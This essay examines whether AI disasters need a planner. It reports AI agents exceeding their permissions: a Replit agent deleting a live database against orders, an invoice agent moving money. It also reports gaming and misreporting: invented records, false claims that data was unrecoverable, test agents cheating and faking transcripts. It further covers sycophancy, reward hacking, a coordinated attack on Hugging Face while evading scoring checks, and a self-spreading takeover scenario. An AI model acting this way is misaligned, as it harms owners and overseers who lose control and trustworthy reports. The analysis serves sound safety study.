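The program adds another answer per hour whenever last week's increase in speed raised the score. It starts at two answers per hour, and for three weeks it helps customers more each week. After that, each extra answer still adds one to the score, but the added speed spoils other answers, which does more harm than the extra answer does good. By week 8 the program does as much harm as good, and by week 13 it gives no more right answers than it did at its best, but nine times as many wrong ones.

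A check during the first three weeks would have shown score and benefit rising together. The evidence for a measure often comes from a period when nobody was optimising hard for it.

Nothing in this example makes plans. If the company caps the speed at six answers per hour, the program stays at six. A planner with the same target might get around the cap by splitting each answer into two messages. But a program that doesn't plan could also find that trick if it tried enough variations, so whether the cap works depends on the range of options as well as on whether the program plans.

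A language model can produce a very wide range of outputs. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) had a model write Twitter posts and repeatedly rewrite them to attract more engagement, with its earlier attempts in view. The posts became more toxic as simulated engagement rose. Nobody retrained the model between rounds, so the feedback reached it only through the text it was given to read. Testing only the first draft would have missed most of the problem, and they concluded that tests on fixed sets of questions are not enough.

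The researchers also studied agents whose tools returned errors. For example, an agent that has to pay an invoice may find too little money in the account and move some from another account without permission. This agent changes course when something blocks it, so it has some of the features of a planner, although its aim is only to pay a bill. The Twitter experiment is a better example of a feedback loop without a planner. In both experiments, side effects grew under feedback, but on a small scale and in settings where the researchers could stop at any time.

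### The flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, because it flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. For this update, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

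User ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward signal based on these ratings, together with several other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement when tested alone. This is OpenAI's early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

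Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Their trial could hardly have exposed the model's flattery, because it relied on much the same kind of approval that had helped to cause the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for flattery and released the model on the basis of the favourable results.

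The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was therefore in use for about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

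User approval shaped the model, whose answers then shaped what users approved of, forming a feedback loop. But the loop ran only about once, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Each cycle also needed people to choose the reward signals, read the test results and decide to launch. A company that retrained its model on each day's ratings and automatically released the result the next morning would have repeated the loop several times before anyone met to discuss it.

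The case is good evidence that a fault of this kind can reach hundreds of millions of people in two days, but poor evidence of a fast catastrophe. OpenAI was worried about mental health and emotional dependence, and such harm would vary greatly between users. The model also did nothing to prevent its own withdrawal.

### The paperclip script

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac (2022) imagines a much larger disaster that starts with a system with no aims, a language model that predicts text. The model has excellent intuition, but it keeps no memories between answers and can manage only the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought at a time. It has no wish to improve itself and has no information about the computer it runs on.

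Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online. The owner asks for a better way, and the model replies with a script of a few lines, which does three things:

1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, it asks the model for code that would carry it out.
3. It runs all of that code.

In the story's true ending, the owner reads the script, decides not to run it and buys the paperclips. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened otherwise. The script might have crashed, or ordered far too many paperclips. (As printed, it misspells the name of a variable, so each request for code would arrive without the idea it was meant to carry out.)

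In the worst case, one of the model's many copies suggests a way to coordinate the others better, such as telling them how much time is left, which requires it to rewrite the program that launched it. The new version prompts for further improvements to itself, and the programs spread to other machines on the owner's network using a command they find in a log. One branch starts to keep its results in a database, becomes much better organised than the rest and shuts them down. The resulting system is powerful, but it is built out of prompts and scripts, and the model inside it is no smarter than before.

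A model that is good enough at finding answers that work will sometimes find a dangerous one, whether or not it aims to use it. Forbidding the model to call itself would not help much, since it could suggest calling another model. If the owner asks only for advice about a paperclip factory, the best advice might be to invent self-replicating machines, which somebody could later misuse.

Veedrac admits that the story includes a planner. The first script already has a goal and a simple routine for pursuing it, so it is a sort of agent. The final system would probably be a full agent if it were clever enough to threaten humanity, and Veedrac thinks any model that kills everyone will do so by means of agents. By the time one branch is shutting down its rivals, the story is describing an ordinary AI takeover. It therefore supports the claim that a planner can arise without anyone intending to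 build one, but it does not show that irrecoverable harm could happen without a planner.

One reader, commenting on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, goes further and argues that agency and the power to optimise are not separate on any reasonable definition of the two. If so, a model that gives such powerful answers was partly an agent from the start. The objection is strongest against the jump from the script to the organised system, where each step requires the model to work out what a coordinated agent would do next. It is weaker against the first answer, which requires only knowing that programs can call language models.

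The point at which a planner enters the process still matters for safety. The owner could stop the disaster by not running a script, and nothing opposed that decision. Veedrac notes that refusing would have been much harder if an agent had wanted the owner to run the code. But this safeguard depends on a person reading the output before anything happens, and many people no longer do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

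### AI that improves AI

The largest loop of this kind is the use of AI to develop better AI. If AI speeds up this research, better AI arrives sooner and speeds it up further. In the well-known version, called recursive self-improvement, one system redesigns itself until it far exceeds human intelligence.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as writing code, generating data, running experiments and comparing results. Specialised services could automate these tasks and together improve AI technology quickly, even if none of them had a goal beyond its own task. The whole stock of tools would improve without requiring any single system to aim at becoming more intelligent. Drexler called the general model Comprehensive AI Services. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a review of the philosophical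 arguments, interprets the model as suggesting that advanced AI need not be agentic by default, but adds that there may be pressures towards agency.

In their essay *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that human-level AI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. Like Drexler, they emphasise many systems, but they give agents a larger role.

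How fast such a loop could go depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose AI capability doubles in a year. With exponential growth, every later doubling also takes a year. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before, the next three take six months, three months and six weeks, and the total stays under two years no matter how many follow. Genewein and colleagues call growth of this general kind hyperbolic. In theory it becomes infinite in a finite time, but they say nobody knows when friction would begin to slow it in AI research.

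Research is only one source of AI progress, so speeding it up would speed up overall progress by less. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning available computing adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3. If AI doubled the speed of research on algorithms alone, that last factor would rise from 3 to 9. Effective compute would then double about 5.1 times a year instead of 3.5, making overall progress about 45% faster. Chip design and fundraising could speed up too, but factories take time to build.

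### What the companies measured in 2026

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of coding-agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). Its November report, summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), covers how often agents finish tasks without human help. In October, they finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

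The speed of a loop depends most on the tasks that agents do worst. If writing code takes half of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before. OpenAI makes the same point about its own work, and adds that the supply of computing power may become a tighter limit as other limits ease. In September, its agents did very little of the high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities.

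Google DeepMind's evidence was mixed. In October, its safety report on one of its models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found that AI had automated some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated the whole process. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term broadly, to include AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models. Both statements can therefore be true, because help with many steps need not shorten the whole process by much. About 88% of the lab's code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

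The strongest evidence of a speed-up concerns Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR judged AI to have probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid helping rival developers.

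Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This increase is much larger than METR's estimate for capabilities, so code volume seems to be a poor guide to progress. It would become a worse guide if managers rewarded engineers for shipping more code.

Research could double in speed and then stay at that speed, so a doubling does not by itself show that the loop gain is above 1. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no bottleneck that would rule out further acceleration, but the companies have not measured the speed-up for long enough to determine whether it compounds.

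### Who could stop it

People can still interrupt the research loop. On 20 July 2026, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it added safeguards.

A later restriction did less to slow work down. On 7 August, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in these workloads fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction. Nobody had to plan to defeat the restriction, because idle computers are expensive and every team had other experiments to run. This resembles Critch's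 production web, in which rivals take over the business of any company that slows down.

The restriction may still have worked, because OpenAI wanted Astra to be secure and was not trying to slow research in general. If the aim is to slow research, a limit on one model may only redirect the work. A limit on total computing power would be harder to evade.

### Fast progress and fast disaster

A model that doubles its test scores every month harms nobody while it stays in a laboratory. Even very fast research causes a deadly disaster only if someone or something uses what it produces. That user would have to be an agent that acts on its own goals, a person who wants a weapon, or many companies that install the same faulty system.

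The loop makes these outcomes more likely mainly by leaving less time to prepare. Suppose a dangerous ability would arrive in 24 months at the present rate, and a defence against it takes 18 months to build, so the defence is ready six months early. If research doubles in speed but work on the defence continues at the same pace, the ability arrives after 12 months and the defence is six months late. Work on the defence would have to go 1.5 times as fast for it to be ready when the ability arrives.

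AI may speed up that work as well. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could do safety research, but it warns against assuming that safety will keep pace, and says that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Some defences also depend on steps that AI does not speed up much, such as passing a law or replacing the transformers in a power grid.

The research loop does not need a planner, but it might produce one through the pressures towards agents that Branwen and Carlsmith describe. Anthropic warns that the risk of people losing control might increase if AI systems could fully build their own successors. A disaster that followed could be fast, and an agent might carry out its last step even though the earlier stages had no planner.

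## Laboratory experiments with interacting language models

Researchers can rerun a simulated market as often as they like, changing one thing at a time, whereas nobody can rerun the Flash Crash without the fund's order to see whether prices would have fallen anyway. Several groups have now run such simulations with language models, whose responses to one another are much harder to predict than those of a program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume.

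### How agents can destabilise one another

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when people want them to compete. It also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures and depend little on the agents' goals. The factor closest to a disaster without a planner is "destabilising dynamics", in which systems that adapt to one another produce runaway effects.

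Hammond and colleagues treat a group of agents as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how some variables change over time. If the agents follow fixed strategies, the variables are their actions and the state of their surroundings. If the agents learn, their strategies are variables too, and each agent is adapting to others that are changing at the same time. Methods that work well for one agent can then fail. In Q-learning, for example, a program keeps a table of the estimated reward for each action in each situation, and updates it after every action. A single Q-learner settles on the best strategy under modest conditions, but several with partly conflicting interests may keep cycling through strategies without settling on any.

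Small changes, such as adding a few agents, can also abruptly change how a whole group behaves. In chaotic systems, tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes, and theoretical work suggests that chaos becomes more common as the number of agents grows. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. Most of the evidence came from small, abstract games between simple programs.

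*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, gives a more everyday example. A few companies sell insurance or energy, and many AI agents shop for households. One seller cuts its price slightly, and all the agents, each doing what its owner asked, switch to it at once. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, so they all leave for the next cheapest seller, which raises its price in turn.

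Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and its purchase, along with circuit breakers that respond when too many agents act alike. But if every agent waits exactly an hour, their purchases will still arrive together, so varying the delay might work better.

### Songs that were popular because they were popular

The agents in the hypothetical shopping example move together because they all see the same prices. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether seeing one another's choices also makes agents move together. It adapts the Music Lab experiment of 2006, in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one.

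The new version used the titles and lyrics of 48 AI-generated songs. Each agent had an invented identity with its own taste in music. It picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. The researchers ran the experiment separately with 13 models. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without knowing what the others had done. The other agents were split into 16 groups of 720 and saw how many recommendations each song had received so far in their own group. Eight groups saw the songs in random order, and eight saw the most recommended songs first. Every count started at zero, so all the recommendations an agent saw came from other agents.

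To measure herding, the researchers compared each song's share of recommendations in a group, *p*, with its share among the independent agents, *q*. They summed *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all the songs, which gives zero if the shares are identical. A song that rises from 2% to 20% adds about 0.46. On this measure, the language models moved about nine times as far from their independent judgements as people had when the songs were in random order, and four times as far when the popular songs came first. GPT-5 came close to the human result with ranked songs, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, moved more than eight times as far as people.

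A song's popularity depended a lot on luck at the start. When songs were ranked, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did, for all 13 models. The same was true of people, but their later choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups. The language models showed no consistent correction, as some groups moved closer to their independent judgements in the second half and others moved further away. With ranked songs, the average change was near zero.

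The errors therefore persisted even though no agent was trying to keep a bad song popular. This is a small counterexample to the idea that harm lasts only if something acts to maintain it, although the groups might have corrected themselves in a longer experiment.

More capable models herded less, and Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to do better on simple tasks like this one. They warn that harder tasks, or pressure from other agents, could increase herding. Herding also fell when each agent assessed 12 songs instead of four, presumably because it then relied less on the counts to decide what to read.

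The comparison with people is rough because the people listened to real songs and chose how many to try. Also, the agents in each group all ran on the same model, and none gained anything by being right. A market tests how agents behave when they do gain from being right.

### Bubbles in simulated markets

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) replaced the people in a 2008 market experiment with language models. Six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods and earn more the more accurate their forecasts are. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period, and cash earns 5% interest, so the asset is worth 3/0.05, or 60. The agents know the average dividend and the interest rate. But their forecasts also set the price, which is (average forecast + 3)/1.05.

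The gap between the price and 60 therefore equals the average gap between the forecasts and 60, divided by 1.05. If all the agents expect the gap to be *g* times the last one they saw, the loop gain is *g*/1.05. If they expect no change, the gain is about 0.95 and the price drifts back to 60. If they expect the gap to be 30% larger, the gain is about 1.24 and the price moves further and further from 60 until it nears 1,000, the experiment's limit on forecasts.

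The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. They first tested 15 models, each trading only with copies of itself.

| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average periods from start to peak | Average periods from peak to half the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
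| o3-mini | 100% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| The other ten models | 0% | – | – |

All five bubble-forming models inflated prices faster than people did, and four of them took longer to bring prices down. Bubbles seem to require some ability to reason, since Qwen3-14B stopped forming them when the researchers turned its reasoning off. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, two of the most capable models, calculated that the asset was worth 60 and stayed at or very near that price. Saxena and colleagues conclude that models of middling ability are the most likely to form bubbles. The reasoning model o3 fits this conclusion poorly because it formed a bubble every time, although its prices mostly rose too slowly to count as speculation by the researchers' test.

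In a further experiment, six different models traded in one market over 50 runs. When each model traded only with copies of itself, two always formed bubbles and the other four never did. The mixed-market runs differed only in their random seeds, yet 26 of them produced a bubble. In six of those 26, the first 25 periods were fairly calm, so a shorter test would have missed most of the instability.

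Neither of the two bubble-forming models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, could have pushed prices that high alone. Both stopped forecasting 60 once doing so earned them little, and began to follow the trend. To see how each adapted, the researchers put a single copy of one or the other in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. For a while GPT-5 Mini combined the trend with its estimate of true value, and on average it reduced the price swings. Gemini-3-Flash predicted the other agents' forecasts and took them into account. It earned 536 points per period, compared with GPT-5 Mini's 320, but made the swings larger. Testing each model only with its own copies would not have revealed this difference, because the two had behaved almost identically in those markets.

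*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found much less instability. Its agents bought and sold shares instead of only forecasting prices. Each market had 20 copies of one model and lasted 30 periods. Every share paid a fixed 14 units at the end and was worth 14 units throughout. The researchers also ran 19 markets with people, in which the average price typically missed the true value by about 21 units, more than the share was worth. The typical error was 5 units for GPT-3.5, the worst of the six models, and 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

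Henning and colleagues also ran three markets with four copies of each model. Prices stayed near 14 in two, and the third had a bubble with a lower peak than the human average. The typical error in these mixed markets was 2.4, about half of GPT-3.5's error among its own copies, so the steadier models seem to have restrained the others. Three runs are too few to show how often such a mixture fails.

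The rules of the two markets may explain much of the disagreement. A trader who knows that a share will pay 14 can profit by selling it for 20, which pushes the price down. Saxena's forecasters earn points for predicting the price, even when it is far from what the share is worth, so a sensible forecaster goes along with a bubble. Real markets contain both incentives. A company's earnings eventually affect its share price, but a fund manager whose clients check performance every quarter may not be able to wait that long.

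People were not consistently steadier than the models in these experiments. They corrected their mistakes about songs but priced shares far worse than the models did. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that AI traders act on their forecasts very consistently, whereas ordinary investors often do little to act on the expectations they report. This human inertia provides some of the slack that Perrow found missing in tightly coupled systems, so it may slow a cascade. The study also found that prompts designed to strengthen the agents' human-like biases made bubbles worse. It leaves open whether the results would hold in markets where AI and people trade together.

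Kohli's model of AI-managed savings had its risk rules built in. Saxena's agents adopted trend-following by themselves, which is stronger evidence that a feedback loop can arise among agents with no shared goal. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how large a real crash would be. They had between six and 24 traders, none of the models could lose real money, and no owner could switch off a losing agent. The simulated markets also ran in numbered periods, so a bubble that took seven periods to form could correspond to seven seconds or seven months.

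### Errors, messages and shared resources

Agents can also pass on mistakes by talking to one another. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added a persuasive agent that argued for a wrong answer to a group of agents debating a question. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points, and more than 30% of the group switched to the wrong answer. The added agent had a harmful aim, but the others spread its error while trying to answer correctly. An honest agent that was confidently wrong might have a similar effect, though the researchers did not test one.

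A malicious message can spread in much the same way if agents that receive it pass it on to the agents they work with. The branching ratio is the number of agents that each affected agent contacts, multiplied by the fraction of those that pass the message on. If each agent contacts ten others and 15% of them forward the message, the ratio is 1.5, and the message can spread through most of the network. A filter that stops half of the transmissions that would otherwise succeed lowers the ratio to 0.75, and an outbreak then reaches only four agents on average, including the first. Without the filter, the same message would have a ratio of 0.3 in an office where each agent contacts only two others.

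A company therefore cannot measure this risk by testing its own agent alone, because the ratio also depends on how other companies connect theirs. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations test their agents together, filter or rephrase messages between agents, and restrict which channels agents can use. Rephrasing could slow the spread of a malicious instruction but would do little to stop an ordinary factual error, which can survive rewording.

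Agents may also harm one another without exchanging messages, by depleting a shared resource. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models draw on a common resource such as a fishery or a pasture. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have used it sustainably. This is closer to irrecoverable harm than any of the simulated bubbles, because an exhausted fishery, unlike a share price, may not recover. People have managed real fisheries and pastures by monitoring use and enforcing quotas, and Reid and colleagues propose similar limits for agents.

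### When planning makes a market fragile

Work by the Wharton economists Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein, with Yan Ji, is evidence on the other side, because planning creates the instability in their simulations. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026) describes a market with a few well-informed speculators, trend-followers who buy when prices rise, and arbitrageurs with limited means to correct mispricing. The speculators are reinforcement-learning programs, not language models.

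*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) compares two versions of trading programs. The reactive version uses ordinary Q-learning and responds only to past results. In an earlier study, such programs often learned to trade less aggressively than competitors would, which raised their profits and made the market less liquid. The planning version also accounts for how its trades will change the market later. After good news, planning speculators buy heavily together and push the price above the asset's new value. Trend-followers buy too, and the speculators sell to them at the inflated price, which then falls back. The reactive programs do not produce this pattern.

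The speculating programs never communicate, and such a scheme should be hard to sustain for two reasons. Once the bubble is large, each program can gain by selling before the others. While the bubble is still small, the others have little power to punish a program that defects. The programs overcome both problems by learning rules based on price thresholds. In the simpler form of these rules, a defection pushes the price past a threshold, the other programs respond by trading aggressively, and the defector loses more than it gained.

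Dou reports that these speculators settle on this destabilising strategy when trend-following is strong. In this market, planners learn to exploit a feedback loop that simpler traders create, much as Gemini-3-Flash earned more by predicting the copies of Qwen3-14B. The trend-followers don't need to plan anything, so reducing automatic trend-following would protect a market against both planned and unplanned bubbles.

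Goldstein argues that AI programs cannot tell a simulation from a real market, so experiments on them avoid a common weakness of experiments on people, who may behave differently in a laboratory. This argument is more convincing for a Q-learning program than for a language model, which may be able to recognise a test. The simulated investors who lose money by following trends are also a weak point, because real investors might stop after repeated losses.

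Existing rules might not stop such programs from colluding if they reached real markets, because regulators have traditionally needed evidence of communication or intent before they act. Goldstein suggests that this approach may have to change for algorithms.

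## Incidents with AI agents in use and under test

An AI agent at a global financial-services company ran up a bill of about $50,000 in under an hour. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

The company had told the agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts, and let it read and change the billing databases directly. One record contained a corrupted value, and the agent's tool for formatting records failed on it. The agent could have stopped or asked a person, but it kept trying to correct the record, made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, and disrupted live transactions. No attacker took part, and the agent's goal throughout was to fix the accounts. Churchill does not say what stopped it.

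The agent made at least 250 calls a minute, at roughly $3.30 each. If the rate was steady, each failed attempt led to about one more, and the cost grew in proportion to time. Such steady growth is less dangerous than harm that keeps doubling, because even a late response helps. Stopping the agent halfway would have saved half the money. Churchill recommends a limit that software checks before every paid call. A limit of 200 calls would have stopped this agent within a minute, at a cost of about $670.

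A spending alarm would have come too late. Amazon's cloud logs show an agent's action within minutes, but the cost takes about a day to reach the billing data, according to InfoQ (2026). Wiggers, in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, describes an agent that set up $6,531 of oversized infrastructure in 24 hours in May 2026. This agent spent money far more slowly than the accounting agent, but its owner still might not have seen the first charges until the day was over.

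### Agents that deleted data

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent that was building an application for a customer deleted the customer's live database, even though the customer had told it to freeze all changes. Cohesity, which sells backup software, reports that the agent also invented 4,000 user records to cover the gap. The agent told the customer that the old data could not be restored, but the customer restored it. In April 2026, another coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells reservation software, according to Lumenova AI (2026).

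A deletion does its harm as soon as the command runs, so a circuit breaker would have to act beforehand. After that, recovery depends on whether a copy survives somewhere the agent cannot change. The false statement that the data could not be recovered was potentially worse than the invented records, because a customer who believed it would have abandoned data that still existed. The statement could have had this effect even if the agent did not mean to obstruct the recovery. Misleading instruments had a similar effect on the operators at Three Mile Island.

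### How 1,200 agents became a group

On 4 July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI sent so much traffic to an internal system for installing software that it failed. OpenAI paused some tests, investigated, and on 6 July switched to a fresh copy of the system. The switch also erased messages that agents had been leaving there for one another without OpenAI's authorisation. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within a day new agents were leaving messages again. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

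Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a test in which each agent had to break into one program by using one specified flaw. In an estimated 30–40% of cases the flaw could not be used that way, so the task had no honest solution, which the test's designers had not intended. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to work alone, and gave some enough computing budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on one internal research model.

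Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agent that posted first had no information about a separate message board that other agents had started about five hours earlier.

The next morning an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave this successor a file of notes, and it began assigning work to other agents. While active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received an assignment traceable to the successor. The group also developed rules that let an agent own a shared piece of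 work, put a hold on it, or veto another agent's plan. Some agents acted as recruiters, persuading others that had nearly spent their budgets to run experiments that might ruin the recruits' chance of passing.

Each agent was trying to pass its own task. Within hours, the group had a way to produce the right answer to any of the tasks. But the agents had read a paper about the test, and they expected the scoring software to check how they had reached their answers and fail those that had cheated. Most of their joint work went into evading this check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

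Early on 11 July, one agent gained access to private data at Hugging Face and told the others. During the day, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Nobody has explained why, but Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the runs, since the agents hadn't expected their budgets to run out together. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The group had existed for less than five days, and its attack had been at full strength for less than a day.

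### What the investigators could not see

The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read. AI assistants did most of the reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The assistants made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that the assistants' summaries may exaggerate how well those agents coordinated. They also could not rule out that the assistants had lied to them.

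Agents had faked entries in at least 96 of the transcripts used as evidence, or about 7%. The fakes that investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but better fakes would have been harder to find.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and after 13 July agents went further into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which led to the shutdown of 20 July. Both fell outside the period under investigation. The inquiry also did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not test the main model themselves because OpenAI had deactivated it. Nobody outside OpenAI therefore knows how strongly these agents would have resisted an attempt to stop them, the question that matters most for the argument about irrecoverable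 harm.

### Whether the group had a planner

On one reading, this was a small-scale disaster that nobody planned. Nobody appointed a leader or gave any agent the aim of attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched each agent to solve one puzzle alone, and the first message on the board was a request for help with that puzzle. The attack grew when hundreds of agents dropped other projects because one had reported a success, much as the agents in the song experiment followed one another's recommendations. One agent, quoted in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, recognised that the hacking was outside its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

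The group also re-formed after OpenAI wiped out the earlier one. Little more than a day after testing resumed, new agents had built two boards independently of each other. This resembles Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes, which proceed no matter who carries out the steps, but the resemblance is weakened by the fact that nearly all the agents were copies of one model. Copies that face the same obstacle are likely to find the same way around it. One researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

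The other reading is based on what the agents did after they met. Each predicted the results of its actions and changed course when something blocked it, so each was individually a goal-directed agent. As a group, they had coordinators, specialists, and a line of succession. Members risked their own scores for the group, which agents that merely copied their neighbours would have had no reason to do. When one agent proposed emailing a real person from a compromised account, another vetoed the idea as "social engineering", and Axios reports that the first obeyed. Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI what was going on, and none did.

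By the afternoon of 11 July the group came close to being a unified planner, because the break-in was deliberate and coordinators were assigning agents to different parts of it. But agents interfered with one another's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. The successor that had organised much of the earlier work was never a main coordinator of the attack. It seems to have stopped looking into Hugging Face after the agents it sent to look for a link between the company and the test found nothing.

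Nobody can say whether the attack faded for lack of leaders or for lack of workers, because so many ordinary members stopped at the same time as the coordinators. After the coordinators had gone, some of the remaining agents found that their access no longer worked, and they waited or posted a note about it. The hostile system in the planned blackout would instead have looked for another way in.

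### Planners that arise from a group

Even on a cautious view of the evidence, agents that began with no leader and no common plan had developed a good deal of leadership and shared planning within three days. They could do this because each could plan. The pricing programs that sold Eisen's book and the software that disconnected Spanish power plants would not have organized themselves this way, however many messages they exchanged. The incident is evidence that many small planners can combine into a larger one, but not that tools unable to plan could do the same.

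The group's aims grew in steps, each serving the one before. An agent first aimed to solve a puzzle, then to get a passing score without solving it, then to learn how the scoring worked, and finally to get into another company's systems in case the answer was there. Agents with different puzzles all found information, computing power and access useful. This supports the weaker claims that Thorstad distinguishes under the name of instrumental convergence, but not the strongest, that agents would pursue power until people had none left. At least one agent held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's systems, citing "huge ethical risks", though it kept using the access it had.

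A disaster that starts without a planner may therefore acquire one within days. In the unplanned blackout, the programs that protect each utility's equipment follow fixed rules, so they would never organise. If language-model agents did the same job and could leave one another messages, they might well begin by sharing advice on how to keep their own equipment safe. They could end up working together to stop engineers from reconnecting lines that the agents considered dangerous, even though nobody had built them to oppose the operators.

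The argument that only a planner could do irreversible harm is less reassuring in that case. Even if it is sound, a company that deploys thousands of agents with narrow tasks cannot conclude that no planner will be present later. Testing the agents one at a time would not rule out a planner either, because an agent tested alone has no other agents to organise.

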